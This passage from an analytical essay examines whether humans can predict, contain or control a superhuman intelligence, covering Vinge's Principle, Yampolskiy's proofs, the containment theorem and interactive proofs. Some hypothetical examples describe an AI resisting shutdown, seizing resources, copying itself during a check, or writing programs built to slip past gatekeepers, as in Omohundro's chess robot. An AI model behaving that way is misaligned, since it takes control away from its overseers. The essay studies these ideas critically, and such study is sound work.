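Damien Sullivan, another contributor in 1998, argued from the theory of computation. A universal machine, as Alan Turing described it in 1936, can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given the right program and as much time and memory as it needs. A person following rules with pencil and paper can do the same. Sullivan inferred that a greater mind would differ from a human one in speed and memory, as one computer differs from another, and not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Even if a mind found everything in human science obvious from birth, a broad-minded person might well be able to learn the further truths it reached, given time. Sullivan called this a very vague thesis and admitted that he might never know if he was wrong.

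The physicist David Deutsch claims in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a reply quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference. If they lack something that no equipment could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks that believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural.

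The second half of the dilemma does not work as it stands, because something that people cannot explain may have an explanation that another mind could grasp. Rats, for example, have no concept of prime numbers, but that does not make prime numbers supernatural. McGinn likewise insists that whatever property of the brain produces consciousness is an ordinary natural one.

Deutsch gave a better defence in a 2022 interview published by Dwarkesh Patel as *David Deutsch*. He conceded that no experiment could prove his theory wrong, because it is philosophical. But he argued that people who propose a particular limit seldom explain why it should exist, and that without an explanation they could say the same about anything. Mathematicians can prove that some propositions are undecidable, and he wants an argument of that kind before he accepts that a problem is beyond us. This is a sound reason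 not to give up on any given problem, but it is hardly evidence that people can solve every problem.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But people can do calculus, even though natural selection did not design them for that either. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, the philosopher Michael Vlerick (2014) rejects the inference that some things must be beyond human understanding because the brain is limited. Dennett's example of pencil and paper shows how a creature with a limited brain can understand more than its biology alone would suggest.

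Deutsch's universality also allows a person to be a universal explainer and still go through life without understanding a bank deposit slip. A literacy survey had placed a fifth or more of Americans at its lowest level, where people may be unable to total such a slip, and Patel asked Deutsch whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, but that they would first have to absorb a whole intellectual culture, as migrants have to learn a language.

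He also told Patel that people could add speed and memory to their brains until they matched any other being. If a greater mind had special circuitry for some kind of insight, an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to a human brain. This may be true, but it would not help people without these additions. A reader in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepted that his future self, with enough additions, could understand anything, but doubted that this future self could explain it all to his present self.

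### A derivation of ten billion steps

A universal machine has as much time and memory as it needs, and people do not. Suppose that a superhuman intelligence justifies a decision with a derivation of ten billion steps, each so simple that a reader can check it in one second. A year has about 31.56 million seconds, so a single reader would need

10,000,000,000 ÷ 31,560,000 ≈ 317 years

without stopping to sleep. At eight hours a day it would take about 950 years. No single step need be too hard for a schoolchild, so the derivation is incomprehensible only in practice, but nobody will ever read it through.

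The limits of human memory add to the difficulty. Checking step nine billion may require a result from step forty, and even if that result is written down, the reader still has to find it.

A group of ten thousand people working eight hours a day could get through the derivation in about five weeks, if someone divided it up for them. They would then know that every step was valid, but each of them would have seen only one ten-thousandth of the argument. But a derivation with 10²⁰ steps would take all eight billion people on Earth about four centuries, even if they worked day and night.

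Even a very long derivation might be understandable, though, because a good explanation can be far shorter than the computation it replaces. Adding up the whole numbers from one to ten billion, at one addition a second, would also take 317 years. But the first and last numbers add up to 10,000,000,001, as do the second and second-last, and every other pair moving inwards. There are five billion such pairs, so a single multiplication gives the answer. If a superhuman derivation had a pattern like this, a person might understand it in an afternoon.

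In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions will have no such shortcut. His reason is that there are fewer short sequences than long ones, so no method can shorten every sequence without losing information. For sequences of zeros and ones of a given length, any one method can shorten fewer than one in a thousand by more than ten digits.

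The mathematics is right, but most of those sequences are random, and the decisions of a mind that succeeds in an orderly world presumably are not. Yampolskiy also sets a very strict standard, requiring that people completely understand an explanation that is 100 per cent accurate. In his example, a system weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. If it explains a refusal by citing only the two most important, the explanation is inaccurate because the other 98 also affected the decision. By that standard nobody understands why a kettle boils, since a complete explanation would include every molecule. The two facts may still be enough for an applicant who wants to know whether to apply again.

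A system could restrict itself to decisions that it can explain briefly. Yampolskiy points out that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision, so somebody would have to be willing to accept worse decisions in order to understand them.

### Following a mind without understanding it

Even unlimited time might not be enough for a human to understand a greater mind. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, so well that people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker. Philosophers still argue about whether the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the man doesn't know what his replies mean. Someone who worked through a superhuman mind's computations by hand would be in the same position, and might follow every step without realizing that the result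 was a plan to imprison them.

People can also understand things that they cannot compute. A reader in the discussion of Deutsch's book mentions the Ackermann function, which takes only a few lines to define but grows very fast. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. Nobody will ever write out its value for 5 and 5, yet mathematicians can prove a good deal about how it behaves. Deutsch similarly told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, people could still name it and study its properties. Sullivan's argument therefore needs a further step, because universal computation means that a person could, given time, reproduce what a greater mind does, but not that the person would then know why it does it.

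How much understanding is enough depends partly on what people want it for. In Chomsky's history of gravity, Galileo and his successors thought a theory made sense only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that worked the same way, with parts that pushed on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without any such pushing, which Newton himself thought absurd and Locke found inconceivable. Chomsky believes that nobody ever removed this difficulty, and that scientists settled for intelligible theories of a world they could not make intelligible. McGinn concludes from the same physics that Locke underestimated people, while Chomsky concludes that Locke was right about them. Either way, engineers have understood Newton's theory well enough to put satellites into orbit.

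Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think that McGinn's argument depends on this sort of ambiguity in the word "understanding". People may be able to represent an answer correctly even if they can't grasp it psychologically. If that is right, some truths about a greater mind might never make intuitive sense to anyone, but people could still write them down and use them to make predictions.

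### A superhuman with a human-sized conscious mind

Vinge had no decisive answer to Hanson, but he drew on Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of many agents. A superhuman's society would be far more complicated than a person's, but its conscious part, the top agent that makes decisions from what the others send up, might not seem much deeper than a human being. He thought people were already somewhat like this, since much of what they do, including being creative, happens outside their awareness.

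People could presumably talk to such a being and follow the reasons it gave, but they might not learn much about why it was right. A chess master sometimes can't say more than that a move looked good. The being's explanation could also be clear and honest but still wrong. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up explanations for what they had done.

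In a 2008 interview with David Orban, included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still leaned towards the view that superhumans would be unknowable. He said he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody can see past the event horizon, and he still used the goldfish analogy.

### What either answer would mean for control

Even if McGinn and Chomsky are right, and people can never understand some of what a superior mind knows, they might still be able to control that mind. Chomsky notes that people cannot navigate as bees do, but beekeepers still manage hives. Anaesthetists switch patients' consciousness off and on every day without the theory of consciousness that McGinn thinks nobody will ever have. But bees and patients are not trying to outwit anyone. Closure becomes dangerous when a mind can use facts that people cannot grasp in a plan against them, because no amount of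 schooling would help them understand those facts.

If Deutsch is right instead, a willing student could eventually understand anything that a superhuman intelligence thinks. But the intelligence would have to be willing to teach, and the lesson might take nine centuries, while a decision could take effect the same day. Deutsch's remedy of adding hardware to human brains might let people keep up, but they would then be safer because they matched the machine's abilities, and understanding it would be a side effect. Sullivan doubted that any mind could be beyond human comprehension, but still thought that beings who think a thousand times faster might overwhelm everyone else. He compared people who stayed as they were to chimpanzees being driven to extinction by Cro-Magnons, even though each Cro-Magnon was much weaker than a chimpanzee.

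## Mathematical results on predicting, containing and checking a superior reasoner

Computer scientists have proved theorems about what a weaker reasoner can do with a stronger one. Some are impossibility results, which writers often cite as proof that nobody could predict or control a superhuman intelligence (steps 2 and 3 of the inference). Others, cited much less in this debate, show how a weak reasoner can get reliable answers from a strong one it has no reason to trust.

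### Forecasting the winner but not the moves

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. In Yudkowsky's example, anyone who could predict Deep Blue's chess moves could play at its level by making the same moves. Its programmers at IBM could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves, at least without a computer's help.

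The programmers could still be fairly confident of the result, because they had built the program to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result. As a chess program gets stronger, a weaker player becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

This looks odd, since a game consists only of its moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. If she gives a knight move 30 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but she should give Deep Blue a better chance of winning.

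Suppose that a game turns on ten positions. In each of them the observer can narrow the choice to three moves, only one of which is good, but she can't tell which, so she gives each a probability of one third. Deep Blue finds the good move every time. RandomBlue finds it a third of the time, and its chance of finding all ten is

(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049

Her move forecasts are reasonable in both cases, but they leave out that Deep Blue picks every move for its effect on the result, while RandomBlue's ten moves are each drawn separately at random. For the same reason, she should react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and her prospects are worse than she believed. If RandomBlue makes one, it has probably blundered. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not have this gap between the two kinds of forecast,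 because it could work out the whole game from the starting position.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict the arrival confidently enough to book a flight. One reader objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, whatever route it takes. Another replied that someone who knew the odds at every bounce could work out where the ball would finish, but someone who knew only the odds of each of Garry Kasparov's chess moves could not work out that he was going to win. A third found the example unremarkable, since a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C even though nobody can say when the heating will come on.

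The visitor controls the outcome that matters, catching the flight, without predicting or understanding the route. So people don't need to predict an agent's particular actions to get what they want from it. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict the result just as well but, as with Bostrom's park benches, can't change it.

All of these forecasts depend on knowing the goal. If someone had secretly reprogrammed Deep Blue to move its king to the far side of the board, an observer who knew only that the program was very capable could still predict that it would achieve its goal. But she wouldn't know what the goal was, so she would have no reason to expect it to win.

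She could still infer some things. In an example from Arbital, people who find a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity is for. They could also guess that the machine's purpose is what it has brought about so far. But inferring a purpose from behaviour requires extra assumptions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes a theorem that behaviour alone does not separate what an agent wants from how well it plans, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. A man who loses at chess to his daughter may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose. Neighbours can usually tell which because they know a lot about fathers, but nobody has such background knowledge about a new kind of mind.

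### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's Principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

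The proof shows that no person can predict a superintelligence "precisely and consistently", even if they know its final goals. It does not rule out predicting many of its decisions. If an opponent captures Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can safely capture the opponent's queen in return, a beginner can often guess that it will. A forecaster who was right 99 per cent of the time would not contradict the proof, because she would still fall short of the machine. But if the machine made a million decisions a day, she would be wrong about 10,000 of them, and one of those decisions might be enough to do serious damage.

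The second line of the proof is also less secure than it looks. A reader of Arbital's page on Vinge's Principle pointed out that someone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get its exact moves. This would take extremely long, but operators with a spare computer could do the same thing quickly by running a copy on the same input before they let the original act. They would know its decision in advance without becoming any cleverer. The method fails when they cannot reproduce the input beforehand, for instance because it includes what a stranger will type tomorrow.

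Yampolskiy writes that his result allows better-than-random statistical prediction but limits how well it can do, especially in unfamiliar domains. He also cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on processes so complicated that people can learn the details only by running them, but whose large-scale behaviour is sometimes predictable. He concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe.

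His proof does not mention understanding, and the person in it fails because she is less able than the machine. She would fail even if she understood it well. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the procedure it used to search possible continuations and score the resulting positions, so they knew how it chose its moves, but they still could not predict them. The proof therefore gives little support to step 2, which is about what follows from a failure to understand.

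But the builders of a superior machine have to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do, so they need a way to tell from the design that whatever it does will be acceptable.

### The containment theorem

The best-known theorem about this task starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which are which. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

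In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to properties of what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 instructions, which anyone can check by counting.

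Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They assume that people have defined harm precisely, an assumption that favors containment, and ask whether a procedure could then tell harmful programs from harmless ones. Their proof, first circulated in a 2016 preprint of the same title, has five steps.

1. Suppose that there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm humans.
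2. Take any program T and input I, and suppose that someone wants to know whether T ever stops when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and afterwards carries out some action that definitely harms humans.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. So HaltHarm is harmful if T stops, and harmless if T runs forever.
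5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that nothing can.

The proof is correct, but the dangerous program in it, HaltHarm, has only two instructions and is not intelligent. Superintelligence enters the argument only through the assumption that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a universal computer can run, which is also true of an ordinary laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to a missile launch, and that people use their phones every day regardless. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence could do rather than on the theorem.

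Much also depends on the definition of containment. Here, a strategy counts only if it stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A gatekeeper who refuses everything causes no harm but fails the second condition. A gatekeeper who refuses whenever she is in doubt, which most people would call careful, also fails it.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox raises a different objection, arguing that containment depends partly on how a machine computes. Two machines may give identical outputs even though one of them temporarily writes a secret in its working memory, where an onlooker could read it. Rice's theorem covers only properties of outputs, so Fox thinks it remains open whether any procedure could decide containment. This is a fair objection to relying on Rice's theorem, but the five-step proof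 uses the halting problem directly and seems to hold as long as T can run without leaking anything.

### All programs and one program

As Fox stresses, Rice's theorem is about deciding a question for every program, and it leaves open whether someone can decide it for a particular one. Yampolskiy (2020) likewise notes in *On Controllability of AI* that the containment proof works only for arbitrary programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is plainly harmless. The people who build a powerful machine only have to judge the program they intend to run, and they can write it so that it is easy to judge.

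A single program can still be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, past the number two million, and the safe stayed shut, but this does not prove that it would stay shut at the next even number.

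He also proves that a gatekeeper can have a complete method for confirming violations but not for confirming safety. If a program ever opens the safe, anyone who watches long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching shows that it never will. The gatekeeper can still keep a machine-checkable list that contains only safe programs, though it will leave out infinitely many other safe ones. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run in the core of an operating system, already takes this approach by admitting only those it can prove safe.

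Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems in the same spirit, from parts with proven properties and with a guarantee that the whole always stops. An ordinary neural network always stops because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Its makers could in principle test it on every possible input, but an input of just 100 bits can take about 1.27 × 10³⁰ values, which would take some 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a second program to judge each output, with the system returning a harmless dummy answer if the output is rejected. This always works, provided that somebody can write a program that judges the outputs correctly. The guarantee of stopping is lost if an engineer puts the network in an open-ended loop, as people do when they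 turn a language model into an agent, but limiting the loop to a set number of steps restores it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, thinks this concedes too much. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment. But a general intelligence would rewrite itself, and he proves that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour, and so is no longer general, can be permanently certified as safe. He argues that having a second AI supervise the first would not solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would itself be one and raise the same problem.

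This proof, too, is about all systems at once. A designer could allow only rewrites that come with a checkable proof of safety, but the system would then pass up some good rewrites because it couldn't prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, and Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but neither theorem shows how much ability a checkable system would lose. Competition between developers could make even a small loss hard to accept, as Vinge expected.

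Real computers have finite memory, so none of them can run forever without repeating itself, and a large enough checker could in principle settle any question about them. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about machines with a given amount of memory needs roughly that much memory itself. If the rule covers only what a program does within a time limit, an always-correct checker must, for some programs, take about as long as running them to that limit. The gatekeeper might as well run the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that blocks the forbidden operation. She doesn't need to understand the program to do that, but she does need to be able to recognise the forbidden operation, which is easier if the operation is opening a safe than if it is telling a persuasive lie.

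Most programs are easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest, an eight-step test run wrongly passed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but runs of 128 steps or more passed none. He then wrote programs designed to defeat particular gatekeepers. The seven gatekeepers that took short cuts were wrong every time, while the one that ran the programs to the full time limit was always right. The theorems therefore seldom matter for programs picked at random, but they do matter for programs built to get past the check. A superhuman intelligence with something to hide could write such programs.

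### How a survey grades the proofs

In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark each result as proven, proven without full rigour, or not proven, and note its conditions. They give several of Yampolskiy's own proofs fairly low ratings.

| Claim | Grade | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot predict a superhuman AI's specific actions | Proven, but not rigorously | The proof leaves "superhuman" undefined |
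| People cannot recognise in advance all the harm a superintelligence might do | Proven | The result rests on the undecidability of harm in complex programs |
| People cannot fully understand a completely accurate explanation of some AI decisions | Not proven | The argument treats an explanation as a proof, and assumes that the AI is honest or that people have a full model of it |
| People cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence and still benefit from it | Proven, but not rigorously | The proof works only under "degenerate conditions" |
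| People cannot switch off an intelligent agent | Not proven | It holds only under limited assumptions, and the general question is open |

The survey lists as proven a second result on incomprehensibility, by Arthur Charlesworth. He defines comprehending a system as being able to produce correct proofs about it, and he rules out any system comprehending itself, which would include a superintelligence. People can control themselves to a fair degree without comprehending themselves in this sense.

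The proof of uncontrollability covers only what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, in which the machine takes every order literally. It constructs an order that refers to itself, like "disobey this order", which no machine can carry out. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same argument applies to controlling another person or oneself. But a person who can't obey that order can still obey ordinary ones. The survey leaves open whether people could control an AI that used common sense to interpret their orders.

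Overall, it concludes that 100 per cent guarantees are logically impossible but probabilistic guarantees are attainable. It does not specify what probability would be enough.

### Requisite variety

Chin and colleagues name requisite variety as one of the conditions for control. In 1956 the cybernetician Ross Ashby stated a law of requisite variety, which relates the number of things that can go wrong to the number of ways a controller can respond. For example, a helmsman may want to keep a boat on course in a current that could push it a metre left, a metre right, or not at all.

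| Current | Steer left | Steer straight | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes left | 2 m left | 1 m left | On course |
| None | 1 m left | On course | 1 m right |
| Pushes right | On course | 1 m right | 2 m right |

With all three responses, he can stay on course whatever the current does. If the rudder jams so that he can't steer left, he has no answer to a current that pushes right, and the boat will sometimes end up a metre off. When each response gives a different result for each disturbance, as it does here, the law is

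number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Dividing three disturbances by two responses gives 1.5, so the controller must accept at least two outcomes. A controller with ten responses to a thousand disturbances must accept at least a hundred.

The law doesn't require understanding. The helmsman needs to know which response goes with which push, but not why the current flows, and he could have learned the responses by trial and error or read them off a card. He also has to detect each push correctly and in time, so Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the law as proven under perfect information and infinite speed. They also note that Conant and Ashby's theorem that a controller needs a good model applies only to the best possible controllers. A controller that is merely good enough may not need one.

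Ashby's law of requisite variety suggests that a superhuman intelligence would be hard to control even if people understood it, because it could produce far more kinds of disturbance than people have responses, and produce them faster than people could look up the right response. People can reduce this mismatch by limiting what the machine can do, for example by allowing it to answer only yes or no. They can also ignore differences that don't matter, as a harbour master does who accepts a boat anywhere inside the harbour wall.

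### Checking the work of a prover nobody trusts

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has to judge programs from their code, with no help from whoever wrote them. A weak checker does much better if a stronger party has to convince her of a claim, even if she assumes the party is lying.

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple example in 1977. Suppose that a powerful machine has multiplied two matrices, which are grids of numbers, and that a person with little time wants to know whether the result is right. In this small case, a slash separates the two rows of each grid:

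A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), claimed product C = (19 22 / 43 51)

The last number should be 50. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the checker tosses a coin for each column to get a random list of zeros and ones, r. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If the claimed product is right, the two always agree. With two columns there are four possible lists:

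| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

She misses the error half the time, and for matrices of any size she never does worse than that. To see why, suppose that some column of the claimed product contains a mistake, and sort the possible lists into pairs that differ only in the entry for that column. If the mistakes happen to cancel out for one list in a pair, they can't also cancel out for the other, so at least one of the two exposes the error. After 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses, the chance that a wrong answer has survived is at most

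(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or just under one in a million. For grids with a thousand rows and columns, the usual way of working out the product takes about a billion multiplications, whereas 20 rounds of checking take about 60 million simple steps.

The checker learns nothing about how the machine found its answer, and the machine's intelligence does not affect the odds. Unpredictability can also favour the weaker party, since the coin tosses protect her as long as the machine must commit to an answer before it learns how they fell. If it knew that she was going to use (1, 0), it could put any number of mistakes in the second column undetected.

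In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general form of this idea, the interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier who has little computing power and can toss coins. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, but even a clever and dishonest prover has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

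An interactive proof can even concern something the verifier cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the balls differ, the friend can always tell whether he swapped them. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row would therefore give the man excellent evidence that the balls differ.

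Harder questions need more mathematics. Suppose that a prover claims to know the total of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For the formula 2x + y + 3xy there are only four cases, and they add up to 9. The prover can convince the verifier of this without her adding them up:

1. The prover leaves x open, adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 together, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
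2. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The expression 7x + 1 gives 36, so the prover now has to show that the two remaining cases, with x = 5, add up to 36.
3. The prover leaves y open and sends 16y + 10. She checks that 10 and 26 add up to 36, and picks a random number for y, say 3, which gives 58.
4. She puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula herself. It also gives 58, so she accepts.

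A prover who claimed that the total was 10 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Each expression describes a straight line, and the false line can cross the true one at most once. If the verifier picks from a billion numbers, the false line will almost certainly give a false value at the one she picks, and the prover then has to defend that value with one variable fewer. When no variables are left, the verifier can see the mismatch herself. With 50 variables there would be more than a thousand trillion cases to add up, but the verifier would need only 50 rounds.

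Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a prover can settle for a weak verifier in this way. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about who would win a board game with perfect play, if the rules set a reasonable limit on the number of moves. So an all-powerful prover could convince a weak verifier that White has a winning strategy in a game far too large for her to analyse. She would know that White can win but not how, so she might still lose if she played White herself.

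This is the clearest mathematical counterexample to the idea that people must follow a superior mind's reasoning before they can safely rely on any of its answers. It works only for certain questions, and only if the prover can't tamper with the verifier's coins or computer.

### What a checked answer leaves open

An interactive proof needs a question that can be stated exactly, such as one about a matrix product or a board game, rather than "would this policy be good for the country?" The containment literature has the same limitation. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that harm has a precise definition, and Melo and colleagues assume that someone can write the program that judges outputs. Other researchers have tried to extend interactive proofs to questions in ordinary language by having AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge, but how well that works has to be tested by experiment.

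Even an answer that passes every check may be harmful to act on. Anyone can confirm that 3,599 is 59 times 61 by multiplying. Some encryption systems are secure only as long as nobody can find the factors of a number hundreds of digits long. If a machine published those factors, its answer would be correct and easy to check, but the encryption would no longer protect the people who relied on it. Similarly, a chemist may ask for a molecule that binds to a certain protein and receive one that binds perfectly but also destroys the liver. The check covers only what she asked for, and if the machine is strongly uncontainable, in Arbital's sense, she may not know enough to ask the question that would reveal the danger.

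The verifier can protect herself by acting on an answer only when she understands its consequences as well as its correctness, but this gives up much of what the prover could offer. She has no comparable protection against what the prover does when it isn't answering questions. For example, the proof that White can win would still be sound if the prover were copying itself onto another computer while she checked it.

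## What else must be true for a superior intelligence to take control

A mathematician whose proofs nobody else can follow does not govern her university. Nobody controls the Atlantic, and nobody can forecast its waves a month ahead, but it doesn't rule the sailors who cross it, because it decides nothing. The first half of step 4, that what people do not control rules them, is therefore false as a general rule, and it stays false when people also fail to understand the thing. Before an intelligence can take control of people, four more things have to be true:

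1. It pursues goals of its own.
2. Those goals conflict with what people want.
3. It has a decisive advantage in power, enough to win if people resist.
4. It has an opportunity to use that advantage.

In 1998 Nielsen combined most of these conditions in his Dominant AI hypothesis, which he doubted. Any of the four conditions can fail even if humans cannot understand the machine. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions why a machine would have to want anything to direct air traffic or manage someone's money. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a machine without wants, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and assign probabilities to its explanations but pursue no goals in it. They admit that somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

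Bengio and colleagues mention a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act, as an example of a mind without opportunity. But many such patients can blink, and the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking, so an opportunity can be very narrow.

People might also hand over control piece by piece without any machine taking it, and then none of the four need hold.

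### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a machine with a harmless goal would not itself be harmless, because certain "drives" appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk the next year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

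1. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If it improves its own software, it will play better from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself. It will treat any barrier that its makers put in the way as one more problem to solve.
3. If somebody changes its goal, its future self will stop working for the present one, so it has a reason to protect the goal. An agent that loves books would not want a malicious arsonist to turn it into one that burns them.
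4. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.
5. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them, and a goal that is only about chess gives it no reason to care whom this hurts.

Omohundro concludes that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro assumes that machines able to inspect and rewrite themselves will be consistent in what they want. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. Such a machine would have a reason to remove preferences like these, and Omohundro expects it to become the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks.

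In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into two general claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so people cannot count on an intelligent machine being kind. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If both are right, machines with very different goals could come into conflict with people over the same things, such as electricity and control of the off switch.

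The convergence thesis is a prediction about minds far above our own. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires might be "too cognitively alien to be described in English", and Bostrom would still expect her to try to survive. This prediction is incompatible with the strong Event Horizon view that nothing about such a mind can be known, which leaves no grounds for predicting either danger or safety. It fits better with Vingean uncertainty, in which people can foresee roughly where an agent is heading but not its moves.

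### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow's main objection is that Bostrom infers too quickly that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to make that much, because he cares more about the time it would take. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

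To test the thesis, he supposes that Sia's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably choose. In any choice between two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With more options or a series of choices, he finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology.

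The third bias can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Far more of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger than with stopping, so a Sia with random desires will probably pull it.

Philosophers disagree even about protecting one's own goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can drop a goal without failing to pursue any goal it has, because once it drops the goal, it no longer has it.

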